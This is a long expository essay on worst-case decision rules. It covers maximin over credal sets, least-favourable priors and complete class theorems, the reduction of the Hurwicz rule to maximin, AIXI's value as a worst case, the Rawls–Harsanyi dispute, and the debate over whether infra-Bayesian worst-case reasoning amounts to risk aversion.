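Suppose bet A pays 10 if event E occurs and 0 otherwise, bet B pays 0 if E occurs and 10 otherwise, and a third option pays 4 for certain. The credal set contains every probability p for E. Bet A has an expected value of 10p and bet B has an expected value of 10(1 − p), so each has a worst case of 0, and a maximin agent chooses the third option. No expected-value agent would, because at least one of the bets has an expected value of 5 or more whatever p is.

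The discrepancy disappears if the agent can flip a fair coin to choose between the bets. This mixture has an expected payoff of 5p + 5(1 − p) = 5 for every p, which is more than the certain 4, so a maximin agent now chooses it. An expected-value agent with p = 1/2 values A, B and the mixture at 5 each, so it can choose the mixture too.

The general result is the *minimax theorem*. (Statisticians work with losses instead of utilities, so their minimax rule is maximin here.) For finitely many states and acts, a credal set C, and the set M of all randomised acts m,

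max over m in M of [ min over P in C of EU(m, P) ] = min over P in C of [ max over m in M of EU(m, P) ].

The left side is the most the agent can guarantee. The right side is the best expected utility available under the distribution for which that best is lowest. This distribution is the *least-favourable prior*, P\*. Let V be the common value of the two sides. The maximin act is worth at least V under every distribution in C, including P\*, and no act is worth more than V under P\*, so the maximin act is optimal for P\*. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022) point out in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* that the theorem fails without randomisation. This is why no prior matched the choice of the certain 4.

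A least-favourable prior is gloomy only in the sense that it makes the agent's best achievable expected payoff as low as possible. It need not make bad events likely. In the example, it gives E a probability of one half, because an agent that was sure E was true, or sure it was false, could win 10.

Delatte (2026), in *Existence of Maximin Priors and Statistical Minimax Theorems*, notes that the converse of the result is false, because an act can be optimal for the least-favourable prior without being a maximin act. For example, bet A and the mixture have the same expected value under the even prior, but A guarantees nothing and the mixture guarantees 5. An expected-value agent with this prior may do what the maximin agent does, but its prior gives it no reason to. The two agents are certain to agree only when a single act is best under the prior.

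The same thing happens when the agent can observe something before it acts. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, gives an example with two urns. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. The agent sees one ball and guesses which urn it came from, losing 10 if it wrongly rejects urn 1 and 6 if it wrongly rejects urn 2. Without randomising, it can only guarantee an expected loss of at most 3. If it guesses urn 1 on green, urn 2 on red, and urn 1 with probability 9/22 on blue, its expected loss is 24/11, or about 2.2, whichever urn is in use. The notes show that this is the minimax rule and that it is optimal for a prior of 6/11 on urn 1. But an agent with that prior is indifferent between the two guesses when it sees a blue ball, so it has no reason to choose 9/22 over any other probability.

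A maximax act is always optimal for some prior in C, even when the agent has no coin to randomise with. Let a be a maximax act and P the distribution in C that favours it most. If another act did better than a under P, it would have a higher best case than a, so a would not be a maximax act. Gamble, for example, is optimal for P2. Although the axioms for maximin and maximax are mirror images, as the last section showed, maximin is the more flexible rule. A maximin agent without a coin can choose the certain 4 over both bets, but no maximax agent can, whatever its credal set, because the certain 4 is not optimal for any prior. A maximin agent can also justify any maximax choice by taking P as the only member of its credal set.

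### Obeying the coin

The mixture guarantees 5 only if the agent takes whichever bet the coin selects. Once the coin has selected bet A, a maximin agent again values that bet at 0 and would prefer the certain 4. It could toss again, but it would face the same problem after every toss. An expected-value agent with the even prior doesn't have this problem, because it still values A at 5 after the toss.

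In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) tested whether this matters to people, using a variant of Ellsberg's bets. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. Subjects could bet on white, green or yellow. A bet on white wins 49 per cent of the time, while letting a fair coin choose between green and yellow wins 50 per cent of the time. Raiffa proposed this hedge in 1961. Some subjects could only imagine tossing the coin, while others could choose to have a third party toss it and the experimenter place the bet it selected.

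Some subjects in each condition also watched two videos before choosing. One explained that the coin wins half the time whichever colour comes out of the urn, and the other that no winning probability is known once the coin has landed. Without the coin option, 45 per cent of subjects who saw no videos bet on white, compared with 58 per cent of those who saw both. With the coin option, 37 and 23 per cent did. Each group had only 54 to 60 people, and Kuzmics and colleagues chose to compare the 58 with the 23 per cent after seeing the data, but the gap is large. It suggests that many people who avoid unknown chances will accept the hedge when someone else carries it out. The choices of the 23 per cent who still bet on white fit neither expected utility nor maximin, since the coin option wins more often whatever the urn contains.

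### The complete class theorem

Wald proved a more general result that covers rules besides maximin. One act *dominates* another if it is at least as good under every distribution and better under some. An act is *admissible* if no other act dominates it, and a class of acts is *complete* if every act outside it is dominated by some act inside it. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) describes Wald's *complete class theorems*, which state that, under strong assumptions of compactness and continuity, the acts that are optimal for some prior form a complete class. Under those assumptions, every admissible act is therefore optimal for some prior.

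With two distributions, a graph can show the proof. Each act is a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities under P1 and P2. Safe is at (4, 4), Hedge at (3, 8) and Gamble at (0, 10). The agent can also reach the points between these by randomising, so the available points form a convex region. An admissible act lies on the region's upper right edge, where some straight line touches the region without entering it, and the slope of that line gives the weights on P1 and P2. Safe is optimal if the weight on P1 is at least 0.8, Hedge if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and Gamble if it is at most 0.4. So whichever of the four rules the agent uses on this table, the act it chooses also maximises expected utility under some prior.

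*Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) applies the theorem to agents that follow Wald's approach. Their preferences among acts may conflict with expected utility, but in any single decision problem where they can randomise and commit to the result, they always choose as if they were maximising it. This is weak support for expected value, because the theorem supplies a prior for every admissible choice, however the agent arrived at it. Acting on a prior also does not guarantee admissibility. An agent certain of P1 is indifferent between (4, 4) and (4, 9), though the second is better under P2. A prior that gives every possibility some weight avoids this, as *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* proves for the finite case.

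The match can also fail when there are infinitely many states. Duanmu and colleagues give an example equivalent to a game where the agent and nature each name a whole number, and whoever names the larger one wins 1 from the other. However the agent randomises, nature can name a number that almost certainly beats it, so the agent can guarantee nothing better than −1. But if nature's number comes from a fixed prior, the agent can get as close as it likes to +1 by naming a large enough number, so no prior reproduces the worst-case value. One technical repair is Wald's result, recounted in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), that admissible acts are still limits of acts that are optimal for some prior. Another, from Duanmu and colleagues, restores the match in full generality by using priors that can assign infinitesimal probabilities.

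### Reducing the Hurwicz rule to maximin

Kosoy has shown that the Hurwicz rule also reduces to maximin, with a smaller credal set. Let H(a) be the Hurwicz score of act a, with weight t on the worst case. Let a\* be an act with the highest score, and let Q be the distribution in C under which a\* does best. Now move every member of C part of the way towards Q:

C′ = { tP + (1 − t)Q : P in C }.

Expected utility is linear in the distribution, so the worst case of any act a over C′ is

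t × min { EU(a, P) : P in C } + (1 − t) × EU(a, Q).

This is at most H(a), because EU(a, Q) is at most the best case of a over C. The two are equal for a\*, by the choice of Q. Since a\* has the highest Hurwicz score, no act has a higher worst case over C′ than a\*, so a\* is a maximin act for C′. If another act ties with a\* over C′, its Hurwicz score is at least H(a\*), so it also has the highest Hurwicz score.

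With t = 0.5, the Hurwicz scores in the table are 4 for Safe, 5.5 for Hedge and 5 for Gamble. Hedge scores highest, and its best case is P2. C contains every mixture of P1 and P2, and C′ contains only those that give P1 a weight of at most one half. Over C′, the worst case for Hedge is the even mixture, where it is worth (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5. Gamble is worth 5 there and Safe is worth 4, so maximin over C′ also chooses Hedge.

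The new set depends on the agent's utility function and its options, since both help to determine a\* and Q. Suppose the table gains an act called Reverse, worth 8 under P1 and 3 under P2. Its Hurwicz score is 5.5, the same as Hedge's, but its worst case over C′ is only 3, so the reduction keeps only one of the two best acts. If Reverse is instead worth 9 under P1, its score rises to 6 and it becomes the unique choice. Its best case is P1, so the agent must now shrink C towards P1, keeping only the mixtures that give P1 a weight of at least one half. Adding an option has moved the agent's credal set from one half of the range to the other, even though the agent has learned nothing about P1 and P2.

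When C has only two extreme points, as here, a more stable translation exists, like the one in the last section. With t = 0.5, the Hurwicz score is the average of an act's values under P1 and P2, so an expected-value agent that gives P1 and P2 equal weight makes the same choices from any menu. In general, maximin over a fixed set can't reproduce the Hurwicz rule, because it always satisfies uncertainty aversion, which the Hurwicz rule can violate once there are three states.

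Kosoy is mainly interested in agents with a *simplicity prior*, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. For such an agent, the reduction makes the description of a hypothesis only slightly longer if the utility function is itself easy to describe and t is not too small, because a short program can then work out C′ from a description of C. The hypothesis therefore keeps most of its weight, and the new prior is still a simplicity prior. If the utility function is complicated, the new prior is rather biased. As t approaches zero, C′ shrinks towards the single distribution Q, and the agent becomes an ordinary Bayesian.

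One reply to Kosoy was that the argument does not make maximin fundamental, and instead shows that simplicity priors resemble or justify Hurwicz-like rules. Kosoy answered that it does not justify the Hurwicz rule either, but only shows that an agent that already accepts the rule can rewrite it as maximin with only a small penalty. This result is useful for building a theory around maximin, but it gives no reason to prefer t = 1 to any other weight, because the size of C′ depends on the agent's initial t.

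### More than one decision

An ordinary prior represents an opinion about the world, so it should stay the same when the agent's options change, but the priors that match a worst-case agent's choices change with its options. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a friend he calls Sir Percy, who follows maximin and thinks the probability that a coin lands heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Percy won't pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1.10 on heads, because its worst expected payoff is 44 cents. He refuses the same ticket on tails for the same reason. But he will buy the two tickets together, since they cost $1 in total and always pay $1.10.

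An expected-value agent with linear utility refuses the heads ticket only if its probability for heads is at most 0.455, and refuses the tails ticket only if that probability is at least 0.545, so no single prior would lead it to refuse both.

A similar case arises when an agent with Percy's credal set trades an asset that pays 1 on heads. It buys at prices below 0.4, sells at prices above 0.6, and does nothing in between, whereas an expected-value agent switches from buying to selling at a single price. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, show that this difference disappears if traders use limit orders, which specify in advance what to do at each price. Suppose the price will be 0.45 or 0.55 with equal probability, however the coin lands. An order to buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one has an expected profit of 0.05 on both heads and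 tails, so a maximin agent prefers it to doing nothing. The agent chooses the whole schedule of orders in one decision, and the random price then determines whether it buys or sells, as a coin flip would.

The matching prior can change with the amount of data the agent will see, even if the problem is otherwise the same. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* derives the least-favourable prior for estimating a coin's bias from n flips with squared-error loss. It is a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to √n/2. An agent with this prior estimates the bias as if it had seen √n extra flips, half of them heads. With 4 flips the prior is uniform, and with 100 it is concentrated around one half. An agent whose prior expressed its actual beliefs about the coin would not change that prior merely because it was going to see more flips.

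The prior does stay fixed if a single distribution is the worst for every act. P1 is such a distribution for Safe, Hedge and Gamble, so maximin makes the same choices as an expected-value agent certain of P1 on any menu made from those three acts. Adding Reverse ends the agreement, because Reverse does worst under P2.

### Paranoid Perry and Cautious Caul

Soares also describes two Bayesians who would make all of Percy's choices. Paranoid Perry believes that nature picks the coin's bias after Perry has picked a bet, and always picks the worst bias for that bet. Cautious Caul believes that every bias in the range is real in some part of the world, with a copy of Caul in each part, and cares only about the copy with the worst odds. Both maximise expected utility. Perry is gloomy about how the world responds to the choice of bet, so one belief can explain choices that no prior over the bias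 could. Caul's choices come from unusual preferences rather than unusual beliefs.

Soares thinks both agents are consistent and that nobody should want to be either. In his main example, Anabel and Zara play tennis. One of them wins 99 games out of 100, but the agent doesn't know which. A bookmaker offers odds of 2 to 1 on whichever player the agent chooses. Perry treats whichever player is chosen as the worse one and so refuses the bet, even if the match is already over. The worst-case value of a unit bet on either player is 0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.97.

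A maximin agent can do better by tossing a coin to choose the player. It then wins with probability one half whoever is better, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. It should therefore accept if it can bind itself to the coin's choice and nobody can foresee the toss. Perry still refuses, because Perry expects the better player to be whichever one the coin doesn't choose. Soares's example is therefore a strong objection to maximin for an agent that cannot commit itself. For an agent that can, the objection applies only if the agent shares Perry's assumption, which is strange because the match is over before the coin is tossed.

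Soares also objects that maximin is less cautious than it seems. In one game, an agent chooses between two drawers without knowing which of two boxes it faces. One drawer always wins $2 or $10, depending on the box. In the worse box, the other drawer loses $1,000 with probability 0.99, but a very large prize gives it a slightly higher expected value. The maximin agent assumes that it faces the worse box and takes the gamble. The objection is correct, because maximin protects an agent only against ignorance of the distribution, not against bad luck within it. Soares says that an agent that dislikes large losses should express this in its utility function, and a maximin agent can do that too.

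His complaint that Perry plays defensively forever, whatever the evidence, is less persuasive. Evidence can narrow a credal set, and an agent that has watched Anabel win 50 games can drop the possibility that Zara is better. Infra-Bayesian agents also assign ordinary probabilities to their hypotheses and revise them. But good luck never makes them more hopeful about whatever their hypotheses leave open, so the complaint still partly applies.

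The deepest disagreement is over the basis for distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty. Soares argues that all uncertainty is in the agent's mind, that setting some of it apart is arbitrary, and that a Bayesian becomes defensive anyway on learning that the world is hostile. For example, if someone tosses a coin, looks at it and then offers a bet, a Bayesian can refuse because the offer is itself evidence. A defender of partial hypotheses can agree that all uncertainty is in the mind and still distinguish what the agent can model from what it can't, as in the sequence whose odd bits the agent could not describe. A Bayesian learns that the world is hostile only if its prior contains a reasonably accurate model of the hostility. Soares's reply therefore works for an agent with such a prior, but the case for partial hypotheses began with agents too small to have one.

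### AIXI as a worst-case agent

AIXI, the standard ideal of an expected-value agent, is a worst-case agent under one natural interpretation of its beliefs. Its hypotheses are programs that predict what it will observe, and some of these programs stop making predictions after a finite time. The probabilities of the possible next observations then add up to less than 1. The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies and receives no further reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proposes treating it as ignorance instead. The agent's belief is then a credal set, which contains every distribution that divides the missing probability among the possible continuations.

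To calculate values, they use the *Choquet integral*, which extends expected value to probabilities that do not add up. For a non-negative total reward f and a belief ν, it is

∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, taken over all b from 0 upwards,

where ν(f ≥ b) is the probability that the belief guarantees to a reward of at least b. With ordinary probabilities this equals the expected value. With AIXI's beliefs it equals the lowest expected value over the credal set.

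Wyeth and Hutter prove that if rewards come from a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0, AIXI's standard value is exactly this worst case. In the worst continuation every reward is 0, which is the same as death for an agent that only adds up rewards. Suppose that half the probability leads to a total reward of 10 and the other half is missing. The agent values this at 5 whether it treats the missing half as death or as the worst continuation. A zero-reward continuation is the worst one whatever the agent does, so the two values are equal for every policy.

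The match depends on 0 being a possible reward. In one of their examples, the agent chooses at each step between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 2 but a one-half chance of termination. The reward at step k is weighted by 2^(−k). If termination means death, always taking the first action is worth 1 and always taking the second is worth 2/3. If the agent instead assumes the worst continuation that the reward set allows, which is a reward of 1 at every later step, always taking the second action is worth 4/3 and becomes the better policy.

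A technical advantage of the worst-case reading is that a program can approximate AIXI's value from below if the utility function is continuous, non-negative and can itself be approximated that way. This is not true in general if termination means death. But Wyeth and Hutter say that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not "inherently justify pessimism". One alternative they mention is Solomonoff's normalisation, which ignores programs that have stopped predicting and rescales the rest. In the example with the missing half, this would raise the value from 5 to 10.

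## Is the worst-case rule a form of risk aversion?

Soares advised an agent that dislikes large losses to express this in its utility function, and economists usually understand risk aversion the same way. An agent is *risk averse* if it prefers a guaranteed amount of money to a gamble with the same expected payoff. An expected-utility agent is risk averse when its utility function is concave, so that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Such an agent may know the odds exactly and still dislike the spread of outcomes. *Ambiguity aversion* is a dislike of not knowing the odds. Ellsberg's subjects showed it when they preferred to bet on the colour whose share they knew.

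Soares's Sir Percy, a maximin agent with linear utility, refused to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1.10 if a coin lands heads, when he knew only that the probability of heads was between 0.4 and 0.6. He would buy the ticket if he knew the coin was fair, because his expected profit would be 5 cents. So he is averse to ambiguity but neutral about risk. A risk-averse agent with a concave utility function and a single prior that gives heads a probability of one half in both cases may buy or refuse, depending on how curved its utility is, but it treats the two coins alike because it is neutral about ambiguity.

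### Outcome maximin as a limit

The cruder rule, outcome maximin, does have a close connection with risk aversion. Take an agent with the utility function u(x) = −exp(−kx), where a larger coefficient k means more risk aversion. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent likes exactly as much, which for this agent is

CE = −(1/k) × ln E[exp(−kx)].

An even chance of 0 or 100 is worth about 38 to the agent if k is 0.01, about 6.9 if k is 0.1, and about 0.69 if k is 1. As k grows, the value approaches 0, the worst outcome.

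The same happens with any gamble. If the worst outcome is m and has probability p, the certainty equivalent is at most m + (1/k) × ln(1/p). The probability affects this bound only through its logarithm, and that effect shrinks to zero as k grows. With k = 1, a gamble that pays 100 except for a one-in-a-million chance of 0 is worth about 13.8.

This limit of extreme risk aversion differs from maximin over a credal set. If a coin known to be fair determines whether the payoff is 0 or 100, an extremely risk-averse agent values the gamble at almost nothing, while a maximin agent with linear utility values it at 50.

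### Rawls and Harsanyi

The best-known dispute over whether maximin needs an extreme attitude to risk comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they will turn out to be. One principle he defended, the *difference principle*, requires social and economic inequalities to be to the greatest advantage of the least advantaged (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). Rawls supported it partly by comparing people's choice behind the veil to maximin.

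Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that maximin is irrational. In his example, someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent job in Chicago that requires catching a plane, which might crash. Maximin forbids the Chicago job however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi thought that following the rule amounts to giving the worst possibility a probability of one, or nearly one. The parties in his own account assume that they have an equal chance of being each member of society and maximise expected utility, so they choose the society with the highest average utility.

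Like Arrow's small example against Wald's rule, the Chicago job example works only against outcome maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome. An agent that ranks options by their lowest expected utility across a credal set takes the Chicago job if every distribution in the set makes a crash unlikely enough.

Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, found two arguments in Rawls for the worst-case rule. The first is that a whole life is at stake, so it is reasonable to be very averse to risk, and attending only to the worst outcome is an extreme form of risk aversion. The second is that the parties have no well-defined probabilities to use. Arrow's objection to the first argument was that Harsanyi's utilities come from people's choices between gambles, so they already include risk aversion.

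He also showed that the worst-case criterion is a limiting case of Harsanyi's. Let U_i be person i's position on a scale that represents preferences without uncertainty, and let the utility that governs choices between gambles be −U^(−α), which is more risk averse for larger α. Ranking societies by average utility is then equivalent to ranking them by

W = (Σ U_i^(−α))^(−1/α),

which approaches the lowest U_i as α grows. Suppose that two people have 1 and 9 in one society and 2 and 3 in another. The first society has the higher average on the original scale, 5 against 2.5. But with α = 1, W is 0.9 for the first and 1.2 for the second, so a moderately risk-averse party already prefers the second.

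*Facing Up to Scarcity* concludes from this kind of reasoning that the dispute is purely empirical. If people were infinitely risk averse about their place in society, their utility functions would reflect it, and maximising expected utility would give Rawls's answer.

This is a good reply to someone who defends maximin by appealing to risk aversion, but Rawls came to reject that defence. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called the criterion of equity and the rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things" and offered reasons for the first that did not depend on the second. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, traces how Rawls later denied that his parties are risk averse and agreed that such an assumption would make his argument very weak. Rawls objected to giving each identity an equal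 probability without any evidence. His argument therefore depends on the second of Arrow's two points, the lack of probabilities.

Gustafsson argues that the parties would reject the difference principle even without those probabilities. In his main example, society can choose between two arrangements. Under A, a fair coin decides whether Alice gets a well-being of 5 and Bob gets 1, or the reverse. Under B, both get 2. If the principle is applied to final outcomes, it selects B, because the worst-off person always gets 1 under A. Yet A gives both Alice and Bob an expected well-being of 3, so each party can see that A is better for them, whichever person they turn out to be.

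Maximin over a credal set also selects A, because A is worth 3 whatever the probability of being Alice. A party would prefer B only if it quite strongly disliked the coin toss itself. With exponential utility over well-being, k would have to be above about 0.61. In this example, not knowing who one is creates ambiguity, while the coin creates only risk. The difference principle, if applied to final outcomes, requires equal caution about both.

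Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, denies that either Rawls or Harsanyi made a technical mistake in decision theory. On this account, Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, and Harsanyi makes them equal to model impersonality. If that is right, the dispute gives little guidance to an agent that really doesn't know the probabilities, because Rawls and Harsanyi had moral reasons for limiting what the parties behind the veil know.

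### Rewriting risk aversion as a worst case

Kosoy and Appel defended the link between the worst-case rule and risk aversion using a theorem that turns risk-averse valuations into worst cases. They did not derive the rule from risk aversion.

Let the valuation h assign a number to every reward function f, where f gives a reward between 0 and 1 in each state. The valuation is *monotone* if raising rewards never lowers the value. It is *concave* if the value of a mixture of two reward functions is at least the corresponding mixture of their values. An agent that dislikes spread has a concave valuation.

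The graph of a concave function never rises above its tangents, and it touches each of them somewhere, so the function equals the lowest of its tangents at every point. This is the main idea of *convex duality*. A tangent to h is a linear function of the rewards plus a constant, which can be written as m(f) + b. Because h is monotone, m never gives a state negative weight, so m and b together form an a-measure. With a continuity condition, and with h scaled so that a reward of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere is worth 1,

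h(f) = min over (m, b) of [ m(f) + b ].

The minimum is over a set of a-measures that depends on h but not on f. (Strictly, it may be a limit that no member of the set attains.)

For example, an ordinary risk-averse agent might know that a coin is fair and have the utility function u(x) = 2x − x². A sure reward of 1/2 is worth 0.75 to it, while an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth only 0.5. The tangent to u at a point c is (2 − 2c)x + c², and u(x) is the minimum of this expression over all c from 0 to 1. The minimising c can differ between heads and tails. If the gamble pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails, the minimising tangents are the constant 1 for heads (c = 1) and 2x for tails (c = 0). Multiplying each by its probability of 1/2 gives an a-measure with no weight on heads, a weight of 1 on tails, and a constant of 1/2. Since the gamble pays nothing on tails, its value is 0 + 1/2, which equals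 its expected utility.

The minimising a-measure has all its weight on tails even though the agent is certain that the coin is fair. The set of a-measures therefore represents the agent's choices correctly but not its beliefs about the coin.

A credal set is usually not enough for this translation, because maximin over a credal set doubles an act's value whenever all its rewards double. The agent above values a sure reward of 1/2 at 0.75 but a sure reward of 1 at only 1. The constants in the a-measures allow for this curvature.

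Appel concluded that all risk aversion can be interpreted as radical uncertainty about some aspects of the environment, combined with an assumption that those aspects will turn out badly. This is correct for monotone, concave valuations, but people's attitudes to risk are not always concave. Harsanyi mentions someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, which has an expected payoff of only $1, so this person's valuation is not concave over these amounts. A valuation that is convex throughout equals the highest of its tangents, so by the convex version of the same theorem, a risk-seeking agent can be interpreted as a best-case reasoner. The duality therefore gives an agent no reason to be cautious if it isn't cautious already.

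### Worst cases when the odds are known

Financial mathematicians use the same duality for *coherent risk measures*. A risk measure states how much capital a bank must hold against a position. It is coherent if it satisfies four conditions:

- A position that pays at least as much in every state never needs more capital.
- Adding an amount of cash to a position lowers the requirement by that amount.
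- Doubling a position doubles the requirement, and similarly for other multiples.
- Two positions together never need more capital than the sum of what they need separately.

Apart from a change of sign, the defining properties of a coherent risk measure are those of the maximin value in Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof. So every coherent risk measure is the largest expected loss over some set of distributions.

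One such measure, *expected shortfall*, is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst fifth. Suppose a position has ten equally likely outcomes. It loses 50 in one, loses 10 in another, and gains 10 in the other eight. Its expected profit is 2, but it loses an average of 30 over the worst fifth of cases. The corresponding set contains every distribution that gives no outcome a probability above 1/2. The worst of these gives each of the two losses probability 1/2, so its expected loss is also 30.

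The bank can use this set even if it knows that the ten outcomes are equally likely. The set then reflects how cautious the bank is, and only the even distribution in it reflects what the bank believes about the odds. So maximin with linear utility can also express aversion to known risks. Percy is neutral about a coin he knows to be fair only because his credal set then contains just the true odds.

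Another case links worst-case reasoning directly with exponential utility. Hill describes a family of rules that take the worst case over all distributions but add a cost for each, so that an implausible distribution has to make the act look very bad before it affects the value. A model of robustness by the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent belongs to this family. The cost is based on *relative entropy*,

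D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(s) × ln(Q(s)/P(s)),

which is zero when Q equals the agent's reference distribution P and grows as Q moves away from it. For an agent with linear utility,

min over Q of { E_Q[x] + (1/k) × D(Q‖P) } = −(1/k) × ln E_P[exp(−kx)].

The right side is the certainty equivalent of the exponential agent. The proof of the identity uses the distribution Q\*, obtained by multiplying each P(s) by exp(−k × x(s)) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Writing out D(Q‖Q\*) shows that the quantity in braces exceeds the right side by (1/k) × D(Q‖Q\*). Relative entropy is never negative, so the minimum is at Q = Q\*, where the excess is zero.

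For the even chance of 0 or 100 with k = 0.01, the worst distribution once the penalty is included gives 100 a probability of about 0.27. The expected payoff is then 26.9 and the penalty is 11.1, for a total of 38, the same value as before.

An agent that trusts P and dislikes spread therefore makes the same choices as one that has linear utility and fears that P is wrong, as long as the second agent doubts all the probabilities. If the second agent fully trusts some coins and doubts others, it values an even chance at 50 on a trusted coin and 38 on a doubted one, while the first agent, with its exponential utility, values both at 38.

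Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, notes that decision theorists can represent attitudes to risk either in the utility function or in the decision rule. The identity is a case where the two methods give the same results. In this broad sense, the worst-case rule can be a form of risk aversion, but the equivalence equally supports keeping a single prior and curving the utility function.

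### Should beliefs reflect reality?

Shah accepted the mathematics but objected to the conclusions Kosoy and Appel drew from it. He argued that an agent's belief state should "reflect reality", which may conflict with requiring it to express the agent's risk aversion too. He returned to the sequence in which a fair coin produces the even bits and another agent chooses the odd ones. Suppose the agent placing bets can't model the other exactly but suspects that it chooses 1 slightly more often than 0. A risk-averse agent might make a small bet on 1, smaller than a risk-neutral Bayesian would make, whereas an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about the odd bits would not bet at all.

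Kosoy agreed that a credal set can't produce the small bet if utility is linear. Suppose an agent with wealth 1/2 bets x on outcome 1 at even odds, and q is the lowest probability its credal set gives that outcome. Its worst-case expected wealth is 1/2 + (2q − 1)x. This is linear in x, so the agent should bet everything if q is above 1/2 and nothing if q is below 1/2.

More general infradistributions allow intermediate bets. In Kosoy's example, two a-measures generate the belief, 3δ₀ and δ₁, where δ₀ is the distribution that is certain of outcome 0 and δ₁ is the one that is certain of outcome 1. Both constants are zero. If the agent bets x on outcome 1, it has 1/2 − x after outcome 0 and 1/2 + x after outcome 1, so the value of the bet is

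min { 3 × (1/2 − x), 1/2 + x }.

As x rises, the first term falls and the second grows. They are equal at x = 1/4, so the best bet is 1/4, with a value of 3/4.

Shah replied that this means choosing a set of a-measures to rationalise the behaviour, when the facts of the situation should determine the set and the set should determine the behaviour. His complaint is reasonable, because one can infer very little about the agent's beliefs from the bet. An expected-utility agent with logarithmic utility would also bet 1/4 if it gave outcome 1 a probability of 3/4. The 3 in 3δ₀ can't mean that outcome 0 is three times as likely, since the agent is betting against outcome 0.

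Kosoy answered by interpreting beliefs as promises about performance. A credal set promises a given expected utility if the true distribution is in the set and nothing otherwise. A general infradistribution makes a promise that varies with the true distribution, like a fuzzy set, to which distributions can belong by degrees. In the example, let p be the true probability of outcome 1. A value of 3/4 guarantees an expected wealth of at least 1/4 + p/2, which is exactly what the bet of 1/4 provides. This gives the a-measures a clear meaning, but it does not fully answer Shah, because a promise that varies with p describes what the agent wants to secure in each case as well as what it believes.

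Economists have the same difficulty with ordinary credal sets. Hill considers an agent that knows nothing about the mix of black and white balls in an urn. If the agent's credal set contains every possible probability of black, maximin ranks a bet on black below the same bet on an urn known to hold 1 black ball and 99 white ones. The agent could avoid this by using only probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, but an observer could not tell from its choices whether it believed the urn was roughly balanced or was more willing to bear uncertainty.

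One agent is *more uncertainty averse* than another if, whenever the first likes an uncertain act at least as much as a sure amount, so does the second. Hill reports a theorem that, for two maximin agents with the same utility function, this holds exactly when the second agent's credal set is a subset of the first's. A larger set can therefore reflect less knowledge or more caution. This matters if, for example, climate scientists are supposed to supply the facts while the public supplies the values, because the scientists' credal set may already include some of their own caution.

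Hill's preferred solution is to give the agent a series of nested sets. The smaller sets express judgments held with less confidence, and the stakes of a decision determine which set the agent uses. The series represents the agent's beliefs, and how it matches sets to stakes represents its taste for caution. This would let Shah's agent act on its suspicion in small bets and ignore it in large ones, but its willingness to bet would also depend on the size of the prize.

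Appel's answer to the odd-bits example was that a learning agent has several hypotheses. One may leave the odd bits completely open while another gives each a 0.6 probability of being 1. Suppose the agent gives each hypothesis a weight of one half and can bet 1 unit at even odds that an odd bit will be 1, for each of 10,000 odd bits. It could bet every time but stop for good once it is 100 units down. Under the first hypothesis, it loses 100 at worst. Under the second, it almost certainly never stops, and its expected profit is about 2,000. The policy is therefore worth about 950, far more than never betting.

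This is a better answer than duality, and Shah thought it made sense. The agent limits its losses because one of its hypotheses allows the other agent to be hostile, and nobody has to adjust a set of a-measures to fit a preference for small bets. But the calculation already assumes that the agent values the first hypothesis at its worst case. Risk aversion gives no special reason for that assumption, since an agent can express risk aversion through a curved utility function. The case for the worst-case rule therefore has to rest on Kosoy's main argument, which is about the performance the rule guarantees.

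## What changes if the agent assumes the best case instead?

Shah suggested that best-case reasoning would give all of infra-Bayesianism's results, provided the rest of the theory changed to suit. Much of the theory does survive the change, because for any credal set C and utility function u,

max { E_P[u] : P in C } = − min { E_P[−u] : P in C }.

An option's best case under a utility function is minus its worst case under the negative of that function. Gamble, for example, is worth 0 under P1 and 10 under P2. With the signs reversed, it is worth 0 and −10, so its worst case is −10, and reversing the sign again gives its original best case of 10.

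### What a change of sign preserves

Any theorem about the value of a single act under maximin also holds under maximax, with its inequalities reversed. Under maximin a package of prospects is worth at least the sum of its parts, so under maximax it is worth at most that sum. Suppose one prospect is worth 0 under P1 and 10 under P2, and another is worth 10 under P1 and 0 under P2. Each has a best case of 10, but the two together are worth only 10 under either P1 or P2.

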